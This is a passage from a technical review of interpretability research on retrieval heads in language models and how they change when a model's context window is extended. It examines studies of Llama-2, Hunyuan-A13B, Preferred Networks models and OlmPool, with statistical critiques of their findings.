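The original model's scores are probably not averages over all 600 tests. Only two of the 20 lengths fit within its window, so a head that copied perfectly within the window and never beyond it would average 0.1, and the threshold requires more than 0.1. The original model would then have had hardly any retrieval heads, but the paper describes the two models' score maps as strikingly similar.

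It is more likely that the failed tests didn't count. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) keep only the tests in which the model's answer contains more than half the words of the correct one, and they attribute this rule to Wu and colleagues. The code lists a package for measuring such overlap among its required software, which is consistent with this rule. Under it, the original model's scores would come almost entirely from texts of a few thousand tokens, because the model would fail the longer tests.

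The researchers may also have used shorter texts for this model. In the instructions, nightdessert suggests a maximum of 5,000 tokens for users in a hurry, because a few samples are enough to find some of the strongest heads. If the test used 20 evenly spaced lengths up to 5,000 tokens, about 16 would fit in the window. Or the researchers could have rescaled the original model's rotation for the test, which would make it a somewhat different model.

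The meaning of the correlation depends on the lengths of the texts used to score each model. If the original model's scores come from short texts and the extended model's from texts of up to 50,000 tokens, the heads did the same job at more than ten times the length. That would be a stronger result than finding similar heads on short texts alone, though length as well as training could then account for some of the difference between the two sets of scores. If both sets come from texts of up to 5,000 tokens, the correlation shows only that the extended model still uses similar heads on short texts.

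Other evidence suggests that retrieval heads identified on short texts do matter on long ones. Ma and Okazaki identified the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using texts of at most 5,000 tokens. They then generated answers from the model with and without these heads masked, and trained it to prefer the answers it gave with the heads intact. Its average score at 128,000 tokens on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68. When they instead masked the same number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads, the score rose only to 47.19. The training examples were also short, averaging about 560 tokens including the answer.

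In Qwen3-8B the benefit was smaller, and at 128,000 tokens masking random heads worked slightly better than masking retrieval heads (45.86 versus 45.62). Ma and Okazaki attribute this to retrieval being spread over more heads in that model. Both models already had long context windows when the experiment began, so the results support labeling retrieval heads on short texts and using those labels on long texts in the same model. They do not show whether the labels still hold after a model's window is extended.

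### What a correlation of 0.84 can hide

The usual (Pearson) correlation between the scores $x_h$ before extension and $y_h$ after it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_h (x_h - \bar{x})(y_h - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_h (x_h - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_h (y_h - \bar{y})^2}}$$

A few heads with high scores can affect the correlation more than hundreds with low ones, because each head contributes the product of its deviations from the mean scores before and after extension. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, of which 20 score 0.5 both before and after extension. The others all score 0 before, and ten of them rise to just over 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. The correlation is 0.99, even though the number of retrieval heads has grown by half, from 20 to 30.

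By the same arithmetic, if three of the 20 strong heads fell from 0.5 to 0 and three others rose from 0 to 0.5, the correlation would be 0.85. Replacing about one strong head in seven would therefore be enough to explain the reported correlation of about 0.84.

Turnover among weaker heads could be far greater. In a hypothetical case, the ten heads on the published list for the extended Llama-2-7B have the same scores in the original model. The other 23 retrieval heads each score 0.2 after extension, and a different 23 heads each score 0.2 before it. If all other scores are zero, the correlation is still 0.82, only slightly below the reported value, even though about 70 percent of the retrieval heads have changed.

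All this assumes that the figures are Pearson correlations. The conference version of the paper introduces them as Spearman correlations, which compare ranks instead of scores, but calls them Pearson coefficients in the next sentence. The first version mentions only Pearson. If they are Spearman correlations, they are even less informative about retrieval heads, because a head at rank 1 counts for little more than one at rank 50. For example, suppose that the same 70 percent of heads score zero in both versions of the model, and that the 33 retrieval heads exchange scores with the 33 lowest-scoring heads above zero. The rank correlation would still be 0.96, although no retrieval head kept its role.

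Llama-2's strongest heads don't seem to have been completely replaced. Such a change would be obvious in the score maps, and Wu and colleagues report the opposite. The evidence that the strongest few heads kept their role is good for this one pair of models. It is much less convincing for the weaker heads, which retrieve parts of a sentence and compensate for one another. A more direct test is to count how many of the top heads are the same in two versions. Other researchers have since done this over a long training run of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

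### Heads that find the passage while reading the question

The retrieval score recognises only heads that attend to a token while the model writes that token. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look at an earlier moment, when the model reads the question. With $q$ for the tokens of the question and $D^*$ for the tokens of the passages that contain the answer, they score head $h$ by

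$$\frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$$

which is the share of its attention that an average question token gives to the relevant passages. The calculation requires knowing which passages are relevant but not what the correct answer is. They used 70 examples from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, because they expected realistic distracting material to separate heads better than a sentence hidden in unrelated text.

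In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 by the older retrieval score. Random selection would give an overlap of about 1, so the two methods partly agree. Half of the top 64 heads were the same. When Zhang and colleagues masked their top 32 heads, the model failed the hidden-sentence test almost completely. Masking the 32 heads with the highest retrieval scores did much less damage, even though that score comes from the hidden-sentence test.

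Some heads may locate the relevant passage while the model processes the question, and others may copy from it while the model generates the answer. The copying heads would then depend on the locating heads, much as induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Zhang and colleagues don't test this possibility. If it is correct, finding the same copying heads after extension wouldn't show that the whole retrieval mechanism had stayed the same.

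### Heads that write the answer without copying it

Gema and colleagues instead measure what a head writes into the hidden state. In their example, the text links a person called Yuki to the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to the question is "Yuki". A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and make the model more likely to output "Yuki". The retrieval score does not count this, because the head attends to a different token from the one the model generates.

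For each position $j$ in the text, they calculate

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to that position, $v_j$ the value there, $W_O$ the matrix that turns the head's output into an update of the hidden state, and $u_y$ the direction that makes the answer token $y$ more likely. A head's score, called LOCOS for logit-contribution scoring, is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the hidden sentence minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch elsewhere. A head that puts 8 percent of its attention on the right words and writes towards the answer can therefore outscore one that puts 30 percent there and writes something irrelevant.

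They tested the selected heads on NoLiMa, a version of the hidden-sentence test in which the model has to understand the sentence instead of matching its words. They didn't switch the heads off entirely but replaced each head's queries with an average query, so that it could no longer respond to the question. Answer quality in Qwen3-8B, measured by ROUGE-L (another measure of word overlap), started at 0.401 and changed as follows:

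| How the researchers chose the heads | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score on the ordinary hidden-sentence test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. LOCOS found heads that the retrieval score did not identify, but measuring what a head writes accounts for only part of the improvement. Gema and colleagues also tested a simpler method that kept the contrast between the hidden sentence and the rest of the text but used attention alone. Disabling 50 heads chosen this way lowered the score to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, the simpler method did better than LOCOS: disabling 20 heads left the score at 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

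Disabling heads that also pushed strongly towards the answer, but from outside the hidden sentence, did no more damage than disabling random heads. This suggests that selecting heads for pushing towards the answer does not by itself guarantee that removing them will hurt performance.

The effect of the LOCOS heads as a group is more certain than the importance of each head. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were also in the top ten by LOCOS, and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore describe the LOCOS heads as important as a group, but not necessarily individually. Neither detector finds all the heads that matter for every task. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, disabling the heads with the highest retrieval scores did more damage than disabling the LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

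### Preservation under the newer scores

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gema and colleagues compare a model before and after extension. Zhang and colleagues report that heads they identified at 32,000 tokens were also useful for tasks at 128,000, but this was within a single model that already had the longer window. The result for Llama-2 applies to heads that copy tokens literally and may not hold for heads that the retrieval score does not detect.

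LOCOS heads could change in a way that attention scores wouldn't show. Rescaling the rotation doesn't change the value or output matrix, so what a head writes from given hidden states stays the same until the weights change. Long-context continued pretraining can change both matrices and the later layers that use the head's output. A head could then keep attending to "sandwich" at the right moment, and so keep a retrieval score of 0.9, while contributing less to the model's choice of that word.

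The query-focused score would be easier to apply to Llama-2-7B before and after extension. It adds up attention weights, so dilution would also affect it. It needs no generated answer, so a researcher could use the same texts for both versions, all under 4,096 tokens, without discarding those on which one version fails.

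## Retrieval heads in Hunyuan-A13B during 200 billion tokens of long-context training

In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), Liang, Chen and colleagues at Tencent studied the company's Hunyuan-A13B, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters that uses 13 billion of them for each token. They extended its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and trained it on 200 billion tokens. They scored its 1,024 attention heads at the start and after 20, 50, 100, 150 and 200 billion tokens, then counted how many of the top 30 retrieval heads stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next.

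### A model that had already been extended once

According to *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), Tencent first trained Hunyuan-A13B on 20 trillion tokens with a context window of 4,096, then on 300 billion tokens with a window of 8,192. It extended the window to 32,000 with NTK-aware scaling by a factor of 50. If the RoPE base had been the usual 10,000 until then, this scaling would have raised it to about 532,000, which is close to the 500,000 that Liang and colleagues started with before raising the base to 2 million.

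The base had therefore probably risen about fiftyfold before the first measurement, and rose only fourfold during the study. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's initial pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve facts. But their earliest checkpoint already had a 32,000-token context window, so it can't show which heads retrieved facts in the 4,096-token model.

The fourfold rise in the rotary base slows the slowest of each head's 64 rotary pairs by a factor of 3.9, while the window only doubles. Every pair that had not completed a turn within 32,000 tokens slows by more than a factor of two, so the longer window introduces no unfamiliar angles. A quarter of the training data was short texts like those in the original training, which may have helped heads keep their roles. The rest was documents of more than 32,000 tokens, mainly web pages, books, scientific papers and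 code.

### Overlap between successive checkpoints

Liang and colleagues scored the heads with Wu and colleagues' retrieval score and the same threshold of 0.1, but took their test texts from LongBioBench, a benchmark of invented biographies introduced in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The fact to find might be one person's hobby in a text full of other people's hobbies, so a head has to pick it out from many similar sentences.

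They also included the correct answer in the text given to the model, and recorded where each head attended at each answer token. Every checkpoint therefore gets a score on every text, even those it would have answered wrongly. This avoids the uncertainty over how the original Llama-2 model got its scores on texts far beyond its context window.

| Training interval (billion tokens) | Top 30 heads in common | Rank correlation of head scores |
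|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 24 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 | 29 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 | 28 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 | 28 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 | 28 | 0.89 |

Two random sets of 30 heads would have about one head in common, so even the first overlap is high. The later rows also give a rough idea of how reproducible the test is, which the Llama-2 comparison did not. After another 30 to 50 billion tokens of training, the test still picks out 28 or 29 of the same 30 heads, so noise is unlikely to explain the loss of six heads in the first interval.

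The overlaps are easier to interpret than the rank correlations, which can change a lot because of heads that hardly retrieve. Liang and colleagues did not switch off any heads, so neither measure shows whether the model still depends on the same ones.

### The first 20 billion tokens

Almost half of the changes occurred in the first and shortest interval. Six heads dropped out of the top 30 during its 20 billion tokens, compared with seven departures during the next 180 billion.

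When training began, the new base altered the rotation in every head at once, and the training sequences became twice as long. Either change could have affected the ranking, but the study can't separate their effects because every checkpoint after the start included both changes.

Liang and colleagues don't report which base the starting model had when they scored it. If the base was 500,000, the comparison with the next checkpoint includes the effect of changing the rotation. If it was 2 million, the starting model had not yet adapted to its rotation, and some heads may have scored badly only for that reason. The researchers also don't report the length of the test texts. The starting model would have been working outside its window on any text longer than 32,000 tokens.

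Scoring the starting weights with both bases would show, without any training, how much of the turnover changing the base causes by itself. Measuring the effect of the longer texts would take a second training run with the old base. That run might produce a poor long-context model, since *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that keeping Llama-3's base of 500,000 at 64,000 tokens clearly hurt performance.

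Some indirect evidence suggests that models adapt to a new rotation early in training. Yang and colleagues tested checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B saved while its context window was being extended from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Retrieval accuracy on texts of 32,000 tokens peaked after 4,000 training steps, then dipped slightly and levelled off. They attribute the early rise to the model adapting to unfamiliar rotations. The same process might explain the early turnover in Hunyuan-A13B. But Yang and colleagues had no comparison run with the rotation unchanged, and they did not examine individual heads.

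Liang and colleagues scored only retrieval heads, so it is unknown whether previous-token heads or induction heads changed during the same period. If they did, some retrieval heads may have dropped in rank because their inputs had changed.

Many context extensions end before this first interval would have. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) describes an earlier Tencent model that was extended in two stages of about 10 billion tokens each, with results its developers considered satisfactory. For a model extended that briefly, the overlap of 24 heads is probably a better guide than the later 28 or 29, although Hunyuan-Large and Hunyuan-A13B differ in many other ways.

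### From the first checkpoint to the last

Liang and colleagues don't compare the first checkpoint directly with the last, but their stepwise figures imply a minimum overlap. A head that is in the first top 30 and missing from the last must have dropped out in at least one of the five intervals. There were 13 departures in total, so at most 13 of the original heads can be missing:

$$30 - 6 - 1 - 2 - 2 - 2 = 17$$

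The overlap is as low as 17 only if every head that left the list was an original one and none returned. If all 30 heads were equally likely to leave at each step, and none returned, about 19 of the original heads would remain.

The true figure may be much higher, because the same few heads can account for many of the departures. A small change in score can drop a head ranked around 30th from the list, and another can bring it back. Suppose that in each of the last three intervals, the same two heads swap places with the same two others. These swaps add six departures to the total but change only two places on the list by the end, so at least 21 of the original heads remain. Some of the later departures may also be heads that joined the list after the start, whose loss does not reduce the overlap with the original 30. All six heads lost in the first interval may even have returned by the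 end, and the first and last lists may be identical.

Such swaps are plausible because the details of the test affect whether a borderline head counts as a retrieval head. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* found between 81 and 95 retrieval heads in OLMo-2, depending on the lengths of the test texts. Liang and colleagues also read their published score maps as showing largely the same heads throughout. They could easily calculate the actual overlap from their scores for every head at every checkpoint.

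The five rank correlations between successive checkpoints set no useful minimum for the correlation between the first and last. Each correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of ranks, measured from their average, and the five angles add up to about 144 degrees. If all the changes went in the same direction, the correlation between the first and last checkpoints could be as low as −0.81. If the changes in each interval were unrelated to those in the others, it would be about 0.49, the product of the five. If the later changes in rank are mostly test noise, which doesn't accumulate, it would be closer to the 0.73 of the first interval.

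### More retrieval heads, with higher scores

The number of heads above the threshold and the average score of the heads that were already retrieval heads at the start both rose during training. Liang and colleagues take this to mean that long-context training mostly strengthens heads that already retrieve facts.

The rise in the average score is better evidence for this than the rise in the number of retrieval heads, which depends on the cut-off. Heads chosen for their high scores at one checkpoint would normally score slightly lower when tested again, because some of the first scores were high by chance. The original retrieval heads scored higher instead. Still, the average can rise while some of these heads lose their role.

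The model seemed to finish learning much sooner when measured by test score than by perplexity. In the hidden-sentence test, it had to find a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park within texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. It scored close to the maximum after 20 billion tokens of training and 100 percent from 50 billion onwards. Liang and colleagues also measured its perplexity on the tokens of the correct answer, which kept falling until about 150 billion tokens. Perplexity can keep falling after the score reaches 100 percent because the score measures only whether the answer is right. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 60 percent and one that gives it 99 percent may both write the right answer, but their perplexities are 1.67 and 1.01.

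The improvement was large for sentences in the middle of long texts, where the starting model had been weakest. To help explain why, Liang and colleagues ran another version of the test in which they kept the amount of text after the hidden sentence fixed and added more text before it. This increases the number of tokens competing for attention without changing the distance or rotation between the sentence and the answer. In the starting model, perplexity on the answer rose as they added text. After training, it stayed low and changed much less.

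This result would be expected if training had made the right tokens outscore the others by a wider margin, which would make retrieval heads less vulnerable to dilution. However, the experiment measured the model's output rather than its attention, and the longest texts exceeded the starting model's context window.

### Retrieval scores as a training monitor

Liang and colleagues propose using retrieval scores to track long-context training. The scores can be computed directly from the base model, whereas most benchmarks require a model that can follow instructions. To check that the scores reflect useful abilities, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on 440,000 examples and tested it on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The tests were the question-answering part of RULER, three LongBioBench tasks, and MRCR, which tests whether a model can follow references to earlier parts of a long conversation.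 The RULER score rose from 68.68 at the start to a peak of 79.44 after 100 billion tokens of training.

The table shows how each measure correlates with the benchmark scores across the checkpoints. The last correlation, for perplexity, is negative because lower perplexity is better.

| Measure | RULER | MRCR | LongBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of retrieval heads | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Average score of the original retrieval heads | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
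| Score on the hidden-sentence test | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity on the hidden-sentence answer | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.63 |

These correlations are based on only six checkpoints, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The correlations for RULER and MRCR exceed that threshold, some barely, but none of the LongBio correlations do. Even the 0.90 correlation for RULER has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.99. Oddly, LongBio has the weakest correlations, although the retrieval scores come from LongBio texts.

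The significance tests also assume that the checkpoints are independent, but each one was trained from the previous one. Any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly across a single run, whether or not one depends on the other. For this reason, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* makes no claim about cause or timing from its own series of OLMo-2 checkpoints.

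A more basic problem is that the number of retrieval heads correlates with benchmark scores no better than the ordinary hidden-sentence test, which Liang and colleagues criticise for levelling off too early. Both have an average correlation of about 0.75 across the three benchmarks. The average score of the original heads correlates slightly better, at 0.79, and perplexity correlates best, at 0.82 (ignoring the sign), but these differences mean little with six checkpoints.

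Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, also tried the monitor, on a smaller model and with many more checkpoints. They trained a 1.22-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token window, then continued training with a 32,000-token window for about 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion tokens into the second stage, they identified ten retrieval heads and tracked their average score. It rose quickly, then levelled off after about 25 billion tokens. The number of retrieval heads rose from 10 to 13 or 14.

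But the model's RULER score kept improving until the end of the run. Most of the gain came from retrieval tasks of medium difficulty, several of which require finding more than one fact. For example, the score for answering several queries about the same text rose from 18.75 to 45.00. Qiao and colleagues therefore recommend retrieval scores as a signal for early training, alongside perplexity and benchmarks. Their retrieval test hides only one fact in each text, so it may not measure the abilities that improved later.

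## Models trained from scratch and extended under controlled conditions

The Llama-2 and Hunyuan-A13B studies each followed a single model, and the rotation, text length and weights all changed during the extension. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) kept the rotation constant and repeated the extension several times. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with a 4,096-token window, extended the window to 262,144 tokens with another 8 billion tokens of training, and scored the retrieval heads before and after. They mainly wanted to know whether a model retrieves facts better with a few wide heads or many narrow ones, so they compared three designs and trained each one three times.

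### Rotation that needs no rescaling

In three of every four layers of these models, heads can attend only to the last 512 tokens. Those heads can keep ordinary RoPE, like the ones in Mellum 2's short-range layers. The other six layers have full attention. There, only 64 of each head's coordinates rotate, and the rest carry no rotation at all. The RoPE base is just 100, so even the slowest of the 32 rotary pairs turns quickly:

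$$\theta_{31} = 100^{-62/64} \approx 0.0115 \text{ radians per token}$$

The rotation completes a full turn every 544 tokens, or more than seven turns within the original window. Longer texts therefore introduce no new angles, and the developers could leave the rotation unchanged. During the extension, a head's weights and inputs can change, and it may have up to 64 times as many tokens to choose from. Any change in the heads must come from the extra training or the extra length.

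The experiment also can't show how heads respond to YaRN or a higher RoPE base, because these models use neither.

### Retrieval heads before and after

Tokui and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, with the usual threshold of 0.1, on the RULER tasks that hide a single fact. They scored only the heads in full-attention layers. The counts below are averages over three runs.

| Head dimension | Full-attention heads in the model | Retrieval heads before | Retrieval heads after | In both |
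|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 24 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

The nine runs had a total of 52 retrieval heads before the extension and 65 after it, including 51 of the original 52. If the retrieval heads in each extended model had been chosen at random, only nine or ten of the originals would have remained. Six of the 14 new heads were in a single run of the 128-dimensional design.

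The earlier checkpoints needed some help to be tested on long texts. Their rotation works at any length, but dilution still weakens their attention. Tokui and colleagues therefore multiplied the query at position $p$ by

$$a(p) = \frac{\ln(4000 + p)}{\ln 4000}$$

in the full-attention layers. This factor is 1 at the start of a text, 1.09 at position 4,096 and 1.51 at the end of the new window. Suppose a head's target scores 10 above 262,144 equally matched competitors. Without the factor, the target gets 8 percent of the attention, and with it, 93 percent. No weights change, but the models' average RULER scores rose by 8 to 12 points. The extended models were tested without this scaling.

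So the table compares a sharpened model with an unsharpened one. This probably matters little for the retrieval score, which depends only on which token a head attends to most. Multiplying a query by a positive number doesn't change that. The scaling can affect the score only indirectly, by changing the hidden states that later heads receive or the answer the model writes. Still, there are no counts for the earlier checkpoints without scaling.

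The fixed threshold makes retention look better than a ranking would. If training raises most retrieval scores, all the old heads stay above 0.1 while some new ones join them. A list of the top 30 heads, like the one for Hunyuan-A13B, loses a head for each one added. Keeping 51 of 52 heads therefore doesn't show that these models were more stable than Hunyuan-A13B. The paper reports counts rather than each head's score, so the order of the heads could have changed a lot, and a "new" retrieval head may only have moved from 0.09 to 0.11.

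It is also unclear whether the longer texts caused the new heads. The developers did not train any of the models on another 8 billion tokens at the original length for comparison, and retrieval heads in OLMo-2 multiplied during ordinary training. All the extension data came from sources the developers had already used in the first stage, and the main difference was in the code. They had joined files from the same repository into single sequences, and used those of up to 48,000 tokens in the first stage and those of 48,000 to 384,000 tokens in the extension.

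### Training with the attention matrices frozen

Tokui and colleagues wanted to separate changes in a head's own weights from changes in the hidden states it receives, so they repeated all nine extensions with the query, key, value and output matrices frozen in every layer. The feed-forward blocks, token embeddings, output layer and normalisation weights, which together make up 83.4 percent of the parameters, could still change.

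The table gives average RULER scores over 13 tasks and seven text lengths, from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Head dimension | Before extension | Before, with attention scaling | After, matrices frozen | After, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 17.8 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 38.9 | 41.2 |

Compared with the scaled starting model, training with frozen matrices changed the score by −0.01 points for the narrowest heads, +3.97 for the middle width and +7.35 for the widest. Unfreezing the matrices added about 2 points in every design (2.19, 1.85 and 2.32). Tokui and colleagues conclude that wide heads help mainly because the rest of the network adapts to them better, not because their own matrices learn more.

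Training with frozen matrices improved the narrow-headed models by about 10 points over the unscaled starting point. Attention scaling achieved the same gain without training, which is why the figure is −0.01. That figure averages three very different runs, at −5.1, +7.1 and −2.0. All six runs with wider heads improved, by between 0.6 and 11.0 points. With so much variation and only three runs per design, the difference between the narrowest and widest heads is not statistically significant (t-test, p ≈ 0.2).

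Measuring improvement from the unscaled starting model is less fragile and more useful for understanding what happens to existing heads. By this measure, frozen training achieved between 82 and 90 percent of the improvement that full training did, so most of the adaptation to long texts was possible without changing any head's matrices.

The retrieval heads were also mostly the same. Of the 65 heads that passed the threshold after full training, 60 also passed it after frozen training. The run-by-run counts imply that these 60 include at least 10 of the 14 new retrieval heads. These new heads passed the threshold only after the extension, even though their query, key, value and output matrices had not changed. Comparing a head's matrices before and after extension is therefore not a reliable way to check whether its role has changed.

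In all three designs, the average final training loss was slightly lower with frozen matrices than with full training (1.884 compared with 1.911 for 128-dimensional heads), but the RULER scores were also lower, so choosing by training loss would have meant picking the worse models. The differences in loss are small compared with the variation between runs.

### Why attention can change when its matrices don't

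The models normalise each query and key before comparing them. If $x_m$ and $x_n$ are the hidden states at two positions, and $R$ is the rotation for the distance between them, the attention score is

$$s(m,n) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\big(g_q \odot \mathrm{norm}(W_Q x_m)\big)^\top R \,\big(g_k \odot \mathrm{norm}(W_K x_n)\big)$$

Here "norm" divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, and the gains $g_q$ and $g_k$ then multiply each coordinate by a learned number. Freezing fixes $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but training can still change the hidden states through the embeddings and feed-forward blocks. Tokui and colleagues also left the gains trainable so that heads could adjust how sharply they attend. Raising all the gains by 10 percent, for instance, multiplies every score by 1.21. Training can therefore learn some of the sharpening that the scaling formula applied by hand, although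 the gains, unlike the formula, are the same at every position.

The normalisation might also help explain why wider heads do better. With gains of 1, no attention score can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 11.3 for a 128-dimensional head and 22.6 for a 512-dimensional one. A narrow head therefore needs larger gains to score one token far enough above the others in a very long text. Consistent with this, widening only the queries and keys gave an average RULER score of 37.78, while widening only the values gave 31.28. But wider heads also have a larger share of unrotated coordinates, so the cause is unclear from this experiment.

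In a more extreme experiment, *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) froze the query and key matrices of small Llama-style models at their random starting values and trained everything else. The models still developed induction heads. Given up to 30 pairs of symbols and asked for the partner of one of them, they answered correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for an ordinary model. The other weights had learned to produce hidden states that the random matrices turn into useful attention scores. When the researchers instead used the same random attention pattern for every text, accuracy fell to 11 percent.

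A model can perform almost as well when some of its heads use a fixed attention pattern. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) chose the quarter of heads whose attention varied least between texts. Halfway through training, they replaced each of these heads' attention with a fixed average based on position and distance. This raised perplexity by 0.77 percent in a model with 124 million parameters. The heads were presumably mostly positional, since a content-matching head has to attend to different places in different texts.

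Tokui and colleagues also measured how attention changed during their extensions. They used 300 retrieval examples at each of two lengths, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and supplied the correct answer so that every checkpoint processed the same text. They then recorded where each full-attention head attended as the model predicted the first three tokens of the answer. Average attention entropy fell during training in every design, so heads became more focused even when their matrices were frozen. It fell further with full training.

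Lower entropy could just mean that a head attends more sharply to the tokens it already favored. To check whether the order of the tokens also changed, the researchers ranked them by attention before and after training and correlated the two rankings. They treated all tokens below 10,000th place as tied because these receive little attention. Sharpening attention by multiplying all of a head's scores by the same factor leaves the correlation at 1, so a lower correlation means that the order changed. Full training reordered the tokens more than frozen training did.

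Neither measure explained why wide heads did better. The 256- and 512-dimensional designs had similar entropy after training despite their different RULER scores, and at 64,000 tokens attention was reordered more in the 256-dimensional design, which scored lower. Both measures average over all the full-attention heads, so it remains unknown whether the 51 heads that kept their label also kept their attention patterns, or only their most attended tokens.

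The opposite kind of freezing also works. In *Learning When to Attend* (2026), researchers froze the feed-forward blocks of Qwen-based models and trained only the attention and normalisation layers on texts of 128,000 tokens. This consistently outperformed training the whole model, much like the attention-only experiment in *LongReD*. Models can evidently adapt to long texts through either set of weights, so where changes occur during an extension depends partly on which weights the developers train. These experiments don't show which set contributes more to the adaptation when all the weights are trainable.

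### Twenty-six designs with the same training data

The Preferred Networks models differ only in the shape of their heads. A larger project varied several features of attention and found that they strongly affect how well a model can be extended. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens. They then raised each model's RoPE base and trained it on 10 billion tokens with a 64,000-token window. They varied four choices, each of which appears in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo model families:

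- whether the model normalises its queries and keys, which makes training more stable;
- whether several heads share the same keys and values (grouped-query attention), which saves memory;
- whether three of every four layers can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens (sliding-window attention);
- whether the first stage of training uses texts of 4,096 tokens or 8,192.

Most of these choices did little harm alone. For example, adding sliding windows to a model without grouped-query attention lowered its HELMET score at 32,000 tokens by 1.1 points, but adding them to models that already used it lowered the score by 9 points on average. The best model scored 56.4 and the worst 29.9, which is 47 percent lower. The number of the four choices present in a model explained about two thirds of the variation in scores.

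The short-context measures the researchers tried were poor predictors of these differences. Loss at the end of the first training stage explained 29 percent of the variation in later HELMET scores, and the average of 16 short benchmarks explained 17 percent. Even HELMET scores at 8,000 tokens before extension explained only 32 percent. Two models can therefore perform almost equally well on short texts and differ by more than 20 points after the same extension.

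Longer training didn't remove the gap. The worst design still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long-context training than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. The method of extension didn't explain the gap either. When Bertsch and colleagues extended three of the models with YaRN, in two stages of 5 billion tokens, all three scored lower than before, but they ranked in the same order.

Small differences between the models are less reliable. Bertsch and colleagues trained four pairs of models, with the two models in each pair identical except for their random starting weights. On long-context tests, the scores within a pair differed on average by 7.7 percent of the range between the best and worst models, and by up to 17 percent. On HELMET at 32,000 tokens, that would be about 2 points on average and 4.5 at most. The effect of sliding windows alone is within this variation, but the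 9-point drop when they are combined with grouped-query attention is well beyond it.

### What OlmPool shows about individual heads

Bertsch and colleagues examined individual heads but didn't follow any head through the extension. They gave the models 100 long documents and measured each head's attention entropy at positions between 1,000 and 32,000. They also measured how much attention went to the first 100 tokens and to the 100 tokens just before the current one, and compared all these values between models.

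Models that didn't normalise queries and keys had stronger attention sinks, and models with stronger sinks tended to score higher on HELMET. Sink strength explained 38 percent of the variation in scores. This is consistent with sinks keeping idle heads inactive in long texts, but it is only a correlation, and the normalisation may affect sinks and scores separately.

They describe high attention entropy as a good sign too, whereas in the Preferred Networks models entropy fell as retrieval improved. Both findings can be right, because the first compares different models on ordinary documents, while the second compares a model with an earlier version of the same model at the moment it answers a question. But the entropy of a model's heads is a poor guide to whether the model can use a long context unless we also know what those heads are doing.

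Bertsch and colleagues also scored every head for retrieval by hiding a fact in the documents and measuring how much each head attended to it when the model answered correctly. The scores were very low in all the models and differed little between them. The researchers suggest that the models may be too weak for retrieval heads to be identified reliably, or that something other than retrieval heads may determine long-context ability early in training.

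The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the Preferred Networks results, because those models had less than a tenth as many parameters and less training, yet every one of them had heads above the threshold. The scoring may explain the difference, because a head can pass Wu and colleagues' test with only a modest share of its attention on the fact. The training data may also matter. Code and instruction-style examples made up 40 percent of the data at Preferred Networks, and Tokui and colleagues report that adding code improved retrieval in preliminary experiments.

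The 26 models are public. Each comes with 38 checkpoints covering the first training stage and the extension, according to the Allen Institute for AI's release announcement, *OlmPool* (2026). Researchers could use these to score induction heads and previous-token heads in the same model before and after an increase in the RoPE base, and repeat the comparison in all 26 designs without training anything. Comparing the four pairs with different starting weights would also show how much the results vary by chance.

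### How far the small models generalise

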